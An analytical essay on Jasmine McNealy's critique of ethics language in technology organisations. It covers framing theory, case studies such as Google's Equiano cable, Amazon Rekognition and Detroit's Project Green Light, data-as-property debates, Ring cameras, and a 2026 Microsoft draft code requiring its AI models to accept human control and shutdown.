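# Jasmine McNealy's critique of AI ethics language and voluntary governance

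## McNealy's work and the debate over technology ethics

Jasmine McNealy is a lawyer and communication scholar at the University of Florida who studies how organisations talk about the technology they build and use. She argues that when organisations use ethical language, they show the public a technology's attractive features and leave out its history, the people it may harm and their own power, which she says comes partly from this kind of persuasion.

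McNealy's main text on the subject is *Framing and Language of Ethics*, a twelve-page article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. Most of the article's examples date from 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were available to the public.

McNealy draws on her training in mass communication and law. The University of Florida's *Jasmine McNealy, Ph.D* page lists a doctorate in mass communication with an emphasis on media law, a law degree, and a first degree in journalism and Afro-American studies from the University of Wisconsin. She is a professor in Florida's Department of Media Production, Management, and Technology and directs its Infrastructure for Communities, Ecology for Data Hub. The earliest article on the university's list of her work, from 2008, deals with laws against deceptive e-mail. The 2021 article also deals with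 deception and ends with a call for regulators to police misleading ethical claims as they police other commercial messages.

McNealy came to AI through journalism. She told Navaroli (2025), on the technology policy podcast series *Through to Thriving*, that her dissertation examined what happened when journalists obtained unlawfully acquired information. The privacy lawsuits in that material led her to digital privacy in general, then to data governance (the rules on who may collect, hold and use data), and finally to AI, "which is built on data".

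McNealy was a 2018–19 fellow at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. The University of Florida's *Jasmine McNealy Named Data & Society Research Institute Fellow* (2018) describes her project as a study of how marginalised groups learn about surveillance and resist it. She was also a 2018–19 fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and later a faculty associate there. In 2023–24 she was a senior fellow in technology policy at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, where she worked on AI policy for rural areas, beginning with the south-eastern United States.

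### Principles and their critics

The 2021 article appeared several years into the debate over technology ethics. A series of scandals had turned much of the public against the large technology companies. Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested data from millions of Facebook users without their permission. Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage through Project Maven. The news organisation ProPublica had found that an algorithm used in criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Many people in the industry and in universities blamed these problems on a lack of ethics, and they responded with courses, advisory boards and, above all, statements of principle.

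Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan who edited the special issue, reviews this wave in its introduction, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. He cites a count of 36 prominent documents on AI principles, with 2 issued in 2014 and 16 in 2018. A broader 2019 survey that Green also cites found 84 such documents, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* counted 117 issued from 2015 to 2020, with private companies publishing the most. Microsoft, Google and IBM all published principles, including "AI systems should treat all people fairly". Dubai, Japan, Mexico, the US Department of Defense and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also issued their own. Nearly all of this was voluntary governance, meaning that each organisation adopted the principles and policed itself.

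Green counts the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as part of the same movement. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to reduce the "existential threat" from AI, the danger that it might destroy humanity or its prospects. So the movement he criticises included fears about extinction as well as about bias and privacy.

The survey of 84 documents found the same handful of values throughout: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Green distrusts this agreement. He points out that nobody objects to fairness in general, and that disputes begin when someone has to say what it requires in a given case, which the documents mostly did not do. The agreement was also geographically narrow, since most of the principles came from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America.

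Enforcement was even weaker. According to Green, company ethics boards could not veto projects, and professional computing societies could not meaningfully punish members who broke their codes. Thilo Hagendorff, who compared 21 of the major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), thought this weakness was part of the appeal. He argued that ethics has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that a company that writes its own guidelines can suggest to legislators that self-governance makes specific laws unnecessary.

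Green also objects that the principles focused on individual engineers, who were expected to make better design decisions even though they seldom control corporate strategy and often end up resigning if they protest. The discussion left out business models that depend on collecting data about everyone. Inside companies, the people responsible for ethics felt pressure to show that it was profitable. Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees objected and then wrote AI principles, but a few years later it was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts.

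These points lead Green to the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and he reports that industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had them removed. Green also cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley, whose researchers routinely heard speakers at ethics events describe ethics as self-regulation that would head off government regulation.

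This is good evidence of motive, at least for some of the people involved, but weaker evidence of effect. Metzinger gives one participant's account, critics picked the company cases because they went badly, and nobody in this literature measures what the companies would have done without principles or whether any legislature held back because of them. Green offers a historical parallel. In the 1970s, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. They kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and framed the remaining issues as a technical problem that only biologists could competently discuss. According to Green, the purpose was to persuade politicians that scientists could govern themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held its own AI conference at Asilomar in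 2017 and produced 23 principles.

The critics disagreed about how far to push the charge. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote that the whole discourse of "ethical AI" served a corporate effort to avoid legally enforceable limits. Some readers replied that he had ignored the scholars and activists who used ethics to expose harm. Others, including several prominent critics of the industry, agreed with him and said they had never called their own work "ethical AI". Green regards moral philosophy as essential to improving technology and does not want to give up ethics. He treats the dispute as one about who gets to define "ethics".

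McNealy knew these arguments firsthand. The special issue grew out of the Ethical Tech Working Group, which Mary Gray and Kathy Pham founded at the Berkman Klein Center in 2017, and every contributor had been a regular at its weekly meetings. Green and Pham recall in their editorial that members often stopped a speaker to ask what they meant by a particular word, because the person asking understood it differently.

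Green asks whether principles change what a company does, while McNealy examines how the company has described its technology in public statements. This focus explains her unusually wide definition of ethics as the relationship that people and organisations have with a thing when they judge right and wrong. Under that definition, formal codes, product pages and press releases all count as statements of ethics, and she examines each kind.

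### Frames

The method comes from research on mass communication, where a frame is a selective description that makes some features of a subject prominent and leaves others out. Few people work through every fact about a technology, so they rely on a frame for a picture "good enough" to understand it and make decisions about it. McNealy opens with an example from Shannon Mattern, a scholar of media and urban space, who objected to describing a city as a computer. Officials who think of a city as an information processor may plan its parks and social services around data and miss political and cultural life that the data do not capture.

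Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. An equivalency frame rewords the same information. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, trace the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked participants to choose a response to an imaginary disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Participants avoided risk when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but took risks when the same options were described in terms of lives lost, even though "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same result.

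An emphasis frame stresses some considerations over others. For example, one reporter may write about the electricity a dam will produce, while another writes about the villages it will flood. These are different effects of the dam, not different wordings of the same fact. The three frames McNealy criticises in her article are all emphasis frames. They present technology as neutral, data as property and design as centred on the user.

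McNealy cites Cacciatore and colleagues for the distinction, but they drew it to recommend that researchers move away from emphasis framing, a difficulty she does not address. The dam example shows their reason. If readers of the two reports come away with different opinions, the framing may be responsible, or one report may have contained the better argument. Cacciatore and colleagues add that a frame takes hold only among people who already have a way of thinking that fits it, so a loose definition makes framing look more powerful than it is.

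Anyone can check McNealy's claims about omission by looking at what a statement leaves out. Her claim that these frames have a "significant" influence on public understanding needs evidence about readers, and her article contains no study of them. A 1987 study by Iyengar, described by Cacciatore and colleagues, offers some support. Iyengar found that people who saw news stories about isolated terrorist acts tended to hold the individual terrorists responsible. When the stories tied the acts to a wider political context, people were more likely to place responsibility elsewhere and to favour social reform. This is close to the shift in blame that McNealy thinks a lack of context prevents. The support is limited, though, because television news about terrorism is very different from a company's product page.

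To find the omissions she uses a list of four elements that a frame can have:

- a definition of the subject
- an account of where it came from
- an evaluation of its causes and likely effects
- a remedy

A company that defines its product in appealing terms, but doesn't say whom it might hurt or what would happen if it did, has supplied the first element and omitted the last two. McNealy writes that frames *can* have these elements, not that they must. A missing element is therefore not a fault in itself, and the critic has to explain why it belonged there. She holds journalists to a similar standard. In the interview with Navaroli, she said that framing includes the choice of sources and asked whether reporters had talked to the people they were writing about or had only added a few words to a press release.

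### The Equiano cable

McNealy's fullest example is *Introducing Equiano, a subsea cable from Portugal to South Africa* (Francois and George, 2019), a blog post by two members of Google's network infrastructure team. Published on 28 June 2019, it announced a private cable that would run down the west coast of Africa, with a first branch to Nigeria. Most of the post concerns engineering and money. The cable would have about twenty times the capacity of the last one to serve the region, use a new method of optical switching, and be fully funded by Google. One sentence explains that Google names its private cables after "historical luminaries" and that this one honours Olaudah Equiano, "a Nigerian-born writer and abolitionist who was enslaved as a boy".

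McNealy recounts the life of Olaudah Equiano, after whom Google named its undersea cable. By his own account, kidnappers took Equiano as a child from his home in what is now Nigeria and sold him into slavery. He bought his freedom, settled in London, helped found the Sons of Africa, an abolitionist group of formerly enslaved Africans, and campaigned for the city's Black poor. McNealy then relates the cable to the history of the coast it follows. Europe took people, minerals and food from Africa, and she argues that the data of newly connected Africans are the next raw material to be exploited. She notes that Facebook was also planning an African cable, and that Microsoft and Amazon were opening data centres on the continent.

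She concedes that the name can be read as a tribute and that Google "may have done a great thing in honoring Equiano". The company had also named two earlier cables, Curie and Dunant, after distinguished people. But she argues that a cable off South America named after a French scientist has no particular history attached to it, whereas this one lies off the coast from which Equiano "was stolen". The post gives prominence to the honour but does not mention the extraction.

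Critics could object that any short text leaves out nearly everything, and that nobody expects colonial history in a notice about optical switching. McNealy could fairly reply, though she does not say so, that Google brought in the history when it chose the name. The omission is also only partial, since the post mentions slavery, as she acknowledges. Her comparison between data and raw materials is harder to defend, because owning a cable is different from collecting the data of the people whose traffic crosses it, and she offers no evidence of what Google would collect through this one or on what terms.

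When the cable reached Togo in March 2022, Google's announcement, *The Equiano subsea cable has arrived in Togo, first stop in Africa* (Gajria, 2022), again honoured Equiano as a writer and abolitionist but dropped the clause about his enslavement, moving the official description further in the direction McNealy had criticised. Gajria also gave an estimate of the effects on Africans, which the first post had lacked. Citing an economic assessment by two consultancies, he wrote that internet speeds in Togo should more than double between 2021 and 2025, that retail prices should fall by 14 per cent over the same period, and that the cable should indirectly create 37,000 jobs. If these forecasts were even roughly right, the cable promised Togo real benefits, which McNealy's account of extraction leaves out. Gajria wrote nothing about what Google might learn from the people it was about to connect.

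## What company and government statements leave out

In *Technology Ethics in Action*, McNealy uses a hypothetical case to arrive at her broad definition of ethics. A forest stands between a town and a city with a trauma hospital, and a road through it would save ambulances time. People who believe that destroying forest is wrong in itself must reject the road whatever its benefits, while utilitarians, who judge an act by its effects, would probably build it. McNealy adds that both views come from Western philosophy and that indigenous systems of ethics differ dramatically from either.

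McNealy does not choose between these systems. She follows the sociologist Charles Ellwood, who wrote in 1910 that the way a society functions supplies the "raw material" of ethics. Since social scientists study human relationships, she defines ethics as a relationship too. Her definition describes conduct without judging it, so even a firm that sells spyware to dictators has an ethics. When she criticises a statement, she therefore relies on a separate standard, that organisations should describe their technology accurately and fully enough for the public to understand what it may do.

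### Three types of code

McNealy sorts codes of ethics into regulatory, aspirational and educational types. With a regulatory code, an organisation sets rules for its members, monitors them and punishes those who disobey. Her example is the rules of professional responsibility for American lawyers, who can lose their licences for breaking them.

An aspirational code states ideals without requiring any conduct or setting a penalty. McNealy gives an invented example in which a technology company promises to "strive to recognize the humanity of all people". The promise sounds good, but the company does not explain what it means, which acts would fall short of it or what the consequences would be.

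An educational code may also forbid things, but its writers add commentary to explain how they interpret its wording. McNealy's example is again the lawyers' rules, which often come with notes and sample cases. A single document can evidently both bind people and contain explanations, so her types are better understood as features that a code can combine.

McNealy writes that many technology codes are aspirational, but gives no count. Luke Munn, a media scholar in New Zealand, shares Green's complaint that principles are vague and unenforced. He still considered codes a good starting point in an interview introduced by Hendrix (2022), *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*. Engineers could agree, for example, that "transparency" means showing users how a system makes decisions, not sharing all of a company's data. This would move a code towards the type McNealy calls educational.

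McNealy's real-life example of aspirational language is Google's old motto, which she quotes as "Do not be evil". She writes that Google never defined evil and gave the public no way to hold it to the promise. Her claim that Google removed the phrase from its code of conduct in 2018 is slightly wrong. She cites two reports. The link to the Gizmodo report contains the words "nearly all mentions", so at least one mention survived, and the other report dates from 2016, too early to document a 2018 edit. The error does little harm to her argument, because the motto was equally vague whether or not Google kept it.

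### Neutral tools, owned data and the user

People who call a technology neutral can mean that it has many possible uses, that it carries no values until somebody uses it, or that it merely applies science and mathematics. McNealy rejects all three claims. She cites research by Safiya Umoja Noble on search engines and by Virginia Eubanks on the automation of public services to counter the first two. She answers the third by arguing that scientific laws are themselves human interpretations. That argument is too general to show that any particular product isn't neutral, so her case relies heavily on her example.

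McNealy's example is Rekognition, Amazon's software for analysing faces. On its 2019 product page, Amazon called the software fast and accurate, and promoted its low cost and its usefulness for verifying users, counting people and public safety. Amazon did not explain how it had trained the system or whom its errors might hurt. McNealy argues that a reader who learns only what the software can do will assume it is free of bias, though she does not quote Amazon calling it neutral.

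To show that it was not, she cites *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The study is now dated, and even at the time it applied imperfectly to Amazon. *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender, a different task from matching a face to a name, and the products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later tested Amazon's software in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that it misjudged the gender of 31 per cent of darker-skinned women.

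The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no gap. McNealy's statement that face recognition is biased is therefore too broad. But such large differences between products give a police force choosing one more reason to want the information that Amazon left out. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar who also wrote for *Technology Ethics in Action*, reports that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had scaled back their general-purpose face recognition by 2021, after campaigns by activists.

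McNealy's second frame presents personal data as property, which makes it easier to forget the person the data describe. Her example is Project Green Light in Detroit. Participating businesses install cameras and high-speed internet and stream their video to the police, where "civilian crime analysts" look for suspects. The city described the project on its website as a partnership against crime, but the police did not mention there that they used face recognition on the video. McNealy thinks the police might identify people who aren't suspected of a crime, which city officials denied.

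Detroit's omission of a police method is the most serious omission McNealy describes, because residents could not have learned from the page what the police were doing with pictures of them. But it is a poor example of the property frame, because nothing she quotes from Detroit concerns the ownership of data. People can object to the omission whatever they think about property.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to video of a shoplifter. The video came from the shop's security contractor, not from a Green Light stream. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match.

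The third frame is user-centredness, the claim that designers have built a product around the needs of the people who will use it. McNealy objects that designers usually imagine a typical user, who in practice tends to be white and male, and that they overlook people who are affected by the product but never use it.

McNealy's example is a website where Boston residents can look up local services, landmarks, voting information and their political representatives. When the city announced in April 2019 that it was rebuilding the site, it said it wanted a "user focused application", described its tests and quoted some users. McNealy calls this laudable. But the city did not discuss residents who cannot afford an internet connection, or who avoid city websites because they fear surveillance.

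At the end of the article, McNealy returns to the four elements a frame can have (a definition, an origin, an evaluation and a remedy) and says which are missing.

| Frame | Example | What the organisation stressed | What McNealy finds missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Amazon Rekognition | Speed, accuracy and low cost | Evaluation of bias and of harm to marginalised groups; remedy |
| Property | Project Green Light, Detroit | Police and businesses fighting crime together | Evaluation of what happens when data no longer count as representing people |
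| User-centredness | Boston's neighbourhood website | Attention to users' needs, with tests | Evaluation of what keeps people from using the site, and whom that excludes |

### What close reading can establish

No row of the table includes an evaluation, and an honest evaluation of a product includes its drawbacks. Sellers in every industry leave drawbacks out of their advertising, as McNealy partly acknowledges when she writes that "negative impacts are not often selling-points for any product". If she had found only this omission, her criticism would apply equally to advertising for any other product.

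There are two reasons to think McNealy has found more than ordinary selective advertising. First, a bad kettle mostly hurts the person who bought it, whereas the customers for Amazon's Rekognition are organisations, and the people whose faces it analyses have no part in the purchase. McNealy makes this point about non-users when she discusses design, but she doesn't apply it to Amazon, where it would have strengthened her case. Second, Detroit and Boston were not selling anything. A city government owes its residents an account of what it does, so it can't use the excuse that everyone advertises selectively. This makes the Detroit case much stronger than the Amazon one. It helps the Boston case less, because an announcement about a new website is an odd place to expect a discussion of who can afford the internet.

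McNealy's examples show that these organisations left information out of particular texts. They can't show how common such omissions are, since she chose each example to illustrate a point. Measuring that would require, for example, collecting the product pages of every company that sells face recognition, having two people independently check each page for the four elements, and then doing the same for another industry. The texts also don't show whether anyone left the information out on purpose; evidence of that has to come from internal documents or witnesses. A company may also disclose in a technical manual what it leaves off a sales page, but McNealy cites only the sales page for Rekognition.

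One of McNealy's own examples suggests caution about whether these omissions misled anybody. DeepNude was an app that used machine learning to make photographs of women look as though they were naked. Its creators said they had made it for entertainment, a label that McNealy argues "colored how people initially understood the service" by implying fun and legitimate uses. She offers no evidence for this, and the creators withdrew the app after widespread criticism, so many people evidently recognized the harm immediately. DeepNude may be an easy case, though, because anyone can understand its harm from a one-line description, while the bias in a face recognition system is much harder for an outsider to see.

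Fuller statements alone would not be enough. In the interview that Hendrix introduced, Munn points out that a government can release all its data and still leave people no way to get a wrong corrected. McNealy seems to agree, because besides better descriptions she wants organisations to move from aspirational codes to more educational ones and regulators to act against deceptive claims.

### Bietti's warning about "ethics bashing"

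In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, her article in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti argues that these problems don't make talk of ethics worthless. She uses the term "ethics bashing" for trivialising ethics and moral philosophy because companies have misused the words. She mentions the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a conference in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

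Bietti finds three mistakes behind this attitude. First, some critics set ethics against law and ask which problems society can leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules. She replies that people who write and interpret laws constantly make moral choices, and that taking morality seriously leads to a demand for effective laws and outside checks on companies. Second, some confuse ethics with the self-interested politics of a corporate ethics board. Third, some say that ethics is too narrow and that the real issue is social justice, which overlooks that any good ethics must address injustice.

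Bietti's objection to corporate ethics depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. Moral inquiry can be worth doing for its own sake, as a way of questioning one's beliefs, or it can serve another purpose, such as improving a company's reputation. Bietti argues that the more a company pursues ethics for outside rewards, the less moral value the exercise has for society. She adds that ethics work inside companies usually fails even to benefit the public, because companies do not give it the conditions it needs.

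One of Bietti's examples is Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Facebook set up to rule on disputed posts. Bietti accepts that the board may make decisions about posts more transparent. But it draws attention to individual posts and away from the algorithms that decide what users see, which Facebook can go on developing as it pleases. This is close to what McNealy calls an emphasis frame, except that Facebook created the emphasis by setting up an institution.

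McNealy wants better codes as well as regulation, so she is not guilty of ethics bashing, but her definition comes close to one of its mistakes. If every product page and press release expresses an organisation's ethics, "ethics" becomes another word for its public relations, and it is hard to say what a company would have to do to behave ethically when nobody is watching. Bietti's idea of ethics as a form of questioning gives the word more content, but such questioning is much harder to study from the outside. McNealy's definition at least directs attention to texts that anyone can read.

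### Microsoft's draft code for its AI models

Technology companies now write much longer documents than the ones McNealy read. Microsoft AI, for example, published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. McNealy's article appeared five years earlier, so the following reading of the draft uses her categories but is not her own.

Microsoft had used ethical language before. Lily Hu, another contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action*, recalls that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas on responsibility at a 2018 developer conference. Nadella asked engineers to consider "not only what computers can do but what computers should do". Hu thought this was probably a publicity stunt, but asked what good it could do even if he meant it.

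Microsoft's new draft code of conduct sets boundaries on the behaviour of the models it builds itself, known as MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft is 37 pages long, and Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it in a Reuters interview as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

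Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI", which Reece (2026) quotes approvingly on his blog. In McNealy's terms this is aspirational, and hardly more precise than the clause she made up about the humanity of all people. The draft soon becomes more specific. THE Journal (September 2026), in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", reported that Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Unlike "Do not be evil", these instructions are specific enough that testers could check whether a model obeys them.

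These rules are worded like a regulatory code, but McNealy's regulatory type also involves monitoring and punishment. The comparison with lawyers fails here because nobody can take away a model's licence. Under her scheme, the most important clauses would be those that bind the company by stating who tests a model against the code, whether that person is independent of Microsoft, and what happens to the release of a model that fails. The draft is still voluntary governance, since Microsoft is writing the rules for its own products. Microsoft has asked for outside comments (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*), so the final version may differ.

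The code also has a narrower reach than its title suggests. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that it binds Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a business using one of those hosted models cannot rely on it. Microsoft has a separate document for customers, its *AI code of conduct*, which applies alongside the terms on which they buy its services. Customers "must", for instance, take measures to detect fraudulent users and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs. These are obligations in a commercial agreement, and they are closer to McNealy's regulatory type than is a code that a company addresses to its own future models.

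Microsoft's draft code of conduct does better than McNealy's 2019 examples on the four elements of a frame. It defines what technology is for and offers remedies in its rules on control and shutdown. More surprisingly for a company document, it also evaluates a serious danger, whereas Amazon wrote nothing comparable about Rekognition. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports a prediction that superintelligent AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and quotes Microsoft's view that controlling it "is one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced".

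That passage describes a danger to humanity as a whole, whereas McNealy's examples concern particular groups, such as Black residents of Detroit. Someone using her method would have to search the 37 pages separately for those groups. She would probably also notice that the sentence about humanity's challenge presents superintelligence as something people will have to face and omits the companies choosing to build it, including Microsoft. The sentence comes close to the belief that technology "evolves by itself," which McNealy discusses as a form of the neutrality frame. But it is a single sentence chosen from a long document, and such a quotation is no better evidence about Microsoft than it was about Amazon.

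## The case for law and community participation

Organisations have little reason to volunteer the drawbacks that McNealy finds missing from their statements, so she also looks to the law. In *An Ecological Approach to Data Governance*, a talk at Data & Society, McNealy (2020) argued that "how we imagine data leads to how we govern data". She said that Americans imagine data as a single piece of property and govern it badly. Federal privacy law covers some sectors but not others. She saw bright spots in newer laws from California, Vermont and the European Union, but no unifying idea behind them. McNealy (2021) made the same argument to the American Physical Society in an abstract also titled *An Ecological Approach to Data Governance*, and her article on ethics language repeats parts of it.

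### The trouble with owning data

American law students learn to picture ownership as a bundle of sticks. Each stick is a separate right, such as the right to farm a piece of land or to keep other people off it. The state protects these rights and can also limit them. For example, McNealy notes in *Technology Ethics in Action* that Americans technically own their bodies but may not sell their organs. Ownership is therefore more conditional than the phrase "my data" suggests.

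Governments can also take property, such as land, for public use through eminent domain if they pay just compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private development. Owners can also keep possession but lose most of their rights, when regulations restrict what they may do so heavily that courts treat the rules as a taking. McNealy asked whether people want governments to have such powers over their data, since she considers governments among the worst abusers of data.

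She then turned to who could own property and who was owned. Native Americans lost land through Supreme Court decisions as well as through settlement. Slaveholders owned African Americans as property, and the law long denied women many property rights. McNealy drew on the legal scholar Cheryl Harris, whose "Whiteness as Property" argued that American law protected the privileges of being white as a kind of property. McNealy saw a trace of this in research methods courses, where students learn to code men and white people as zero and to treat everyone else as a departure from the default.

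The last difficulty she raises is the rule of capture, under which whoever first seizes a wild animal, or pumps oil from a shared reservoir, owns it. The first neighbour to drill may pump out the whole reservoir and owes the others nothing. Data also have to be captured before anyone can use them, so under this rule they would belong to whichever company collected them.

These arguments against treating data as property are not decisive. Governments distributed property unjustly, but they also distributed the vote unjustly, and the remedy was to extend it to more people. American states have long restricted the rule of capture for oil by regulating where people may drill and making neighbours share the proceeds, so legislators who turned data into property could also write a fairer rule. Eminent domain may even weaken McNealy's argument, because a government has to pay for property it takes,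 whereas police often obtain data from companies without paying the person the data is about. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about police access to phone location records, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in dissent that treating such records as the customer's property might protect them better than existing privacy law.

### GEDmatch and other people's relatives

McNealy's best argument concerns people who never shared their own data. GEDmatch is a website where users upload their DNA results to trace their ancestry. In April 2018 news broke that police had used it to identify Joseph DeAngelo as a suspect in the Golden State Killer case. He later pleaded guilty to 13 murders. DeAngelo had not put his DNA on the site, but a cousin had uploaded theirs, as McNealy told her audience.

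GEDmatch then changed its terms of service to say it might disclose users' data in response to a subpoena or warrant. About a million people had already joined. Users could later choose whether to open their profiles to the police, but in November 2019 the public learned that a Florida judge had let an officer search the whole database, including the profiles of people who had not agreed.

Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for roughly 60 per cent of Americans of European descent. A person who "owns" their genome and uploads it therefore exposes many relatives who had no say.

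After the talk, Sareeta Amrute, an anthropologist who was then Data & Society's director of research, raised the obvious objection that someone might accept the whole critique and conclude that the law should strengthen property rights. McNealy replied that property itself restricts how people can relate to representations of themselves and keep companies or governments away from them, and she returned to eminent domain as an example. Her reply answers the view that ownership gives complete control, but it doesn't address proposals to redesign ownership.

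Legal scholars have proposed such redesigns. Roberts (2018), in *Progressive Genetic Ownership*, argues that genetic data suit "progressive property", which gives weight to moral duties and fair distribution. *Genetic Property Governance* goes further and proposes collective ownership of a person's genome, because a genome has family and group aspects as well as personal ones. Collective ownership would give the relatives of DeAngelo's cousin a claim to the cousin's genome, though someone would still have to decide what to do when one relative wants to help the police and another refuses. Contreras (2019) rejects property rights in individual health information. He warns that they might mainly enrich data brokers, and prefers government regulation combined with compensation for people whose privacy is violated.

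*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), by Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar then at Columbia, gives a stronger answer to Amrute's question than McNealy did. Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another. If a woman sells her shopping history, for example, a lender may use it to judge strangers with similar habits. Those strangers are not her relatives, and nobody could list them all as co-owners. Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot account for these effects and that data need more democratic governance.

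### Four levels and a doorbell camera

McNealy's alternative is ecological data governance, which means governing data as networked representations of people within social and legal systems. She arranges those systems in four nested levels:

- The microsystem is the data, which already carry the labels and biases of whoever decided to collect them.
- The mesosystem is the network of relationships connected to the data, such as the relatives of a person who shares their DNA.
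- The exosystem contains institutions and other structures, including the media, police forces and civil society groups.
- The macrosystem is the political, economic, legal and social environment around all of these.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used the same names for the settings in which a child develops, although McNealy did not mention him. She told her audience that the diagram was too neat. She preferred a photograph of a rainy street in Shanghai, where people, advertisements, shops and laws affect one another at once.

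To apply the idea, she asks whom the data represent and for what purpose, which major institutions are involved and with what effects, and in what political and social environment people collect and share the data. Her example is Ring, an Amazon company that sells doorbells with a camera, a microphone and a motion detector. She played one of its cheerful promotional videos, in which a delivery driver finds a box of snacks on a porch and dances.

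Ring videos show the driver, visitors and anyone walking past, because McNealy says the camera records almost 30 feet into the street. Homeowners usually want the footage for security, but Ring also had other purposes. It used a customer's footage in a sponsored post that showed a woman's face and asked people in one postcode whether they recognised her, though no court had convicted her of anything.

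The institutions included Amazon, the news programmes that broadcast such clips and, by January 2020, as many as 400 police agencies. Ring's terms gave it a permanent licence to the videos, and the police could keep any they received and share them with anyone. McNealy worried that the police might use the faces to train recognition software. As for the environment, she described neighbourhoods where residents sent the police videos of passers-by they thought looked "suspicious". She said the harm from such suspicion would fall unequally on marginalised groups.

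Treating data as property leaves out most of these people, since the homeowner owns the recording and Ring has a licence to it. The questions include them but don't settle what to do. A video of a passer-by may also show a burglar, and McNealy gives no rule for weighing the burglary victim's interest against the passer-by's. Ring has since changed how police can request footage. It stopped allowing requests through its Neighbors app in 2024 and introduced a new system in 2025.

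### Five remedies

McNealy's remedies are spread over the talk and the 2021 article:

- Organisations should make their codes of ethics more educational and re-examine the frames in their public statements.
- Advocates should keep counternarratives in front of the public, meaning accounts that reveal the risks of a technology.
- Regulators should prohibit and punish deceptive commercial messages, including deceptive claims about ethics.
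- Affected groups, especially marginalised ones, should participate in decisions about data, and organisations should respond to what those groups decide.
- Legislatures should pass laws that push organisations towards accountability.

McNealy does not expect companies to give up power willingly, and she objects to leaving individuals to protect themselves against manipulative messages. She therefore wants regulators involved as well as better codes.

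Her model for participation is the Design Justice Network, whose members have held workshops and town halls and done research jointly with the people affected. She conceded that this is "not as perhaps efficient as people want it to be" but said the results were far better. She gave no evidence of those results. One danger is that officials will ignore the people who take part. Another of McNealy's examples is California's stem cell programme, the subject of Ruha Benjamin's book *People's Science*. Patient advocates and people of colour tried to take part in the programme, and McNealy acknowledged that officials had ignored many of their concerns.

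Open meetings also attract an unrepresentative crowd. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings around Boston, and found that speakers tended to be older than other residents and were more likely to be male and to own their homes. A town hall about doorbell cameras might therefore draw mostly people who own them. Organisers could pay people to attend or choose them by lot, though either would cost more. Cities can also give participants formal powers. Oakland, California, requires its police to submit new surveillance technology to a citizens' privacy commission for review before the city council votes on it.

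McNealy's approach is only partly "rights-based". She wants protection that people can enforce, and her reply to Amrute sounds like a demand for a right to privacy. But a right to decide what happens to one's own data would protect DeAngelo's relatives no better than ownership did, since the cousin had chosen to upload. McNealy prefers collective decisions, though she does not say what should happen when a group's decision conflicts with what one of its members wants.

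### What deception law can reach

Action against deceptive claims needs the least new law of the five remedies, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, already enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC's *dark patterns workshop agenda* lists McNealy on a 2021 panel about manipulative online design and its effects on communities of colour.

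Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC goes through three steps:

1. It identifies a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It asks how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it. If the company was addressing a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. It asks whether the point is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do.

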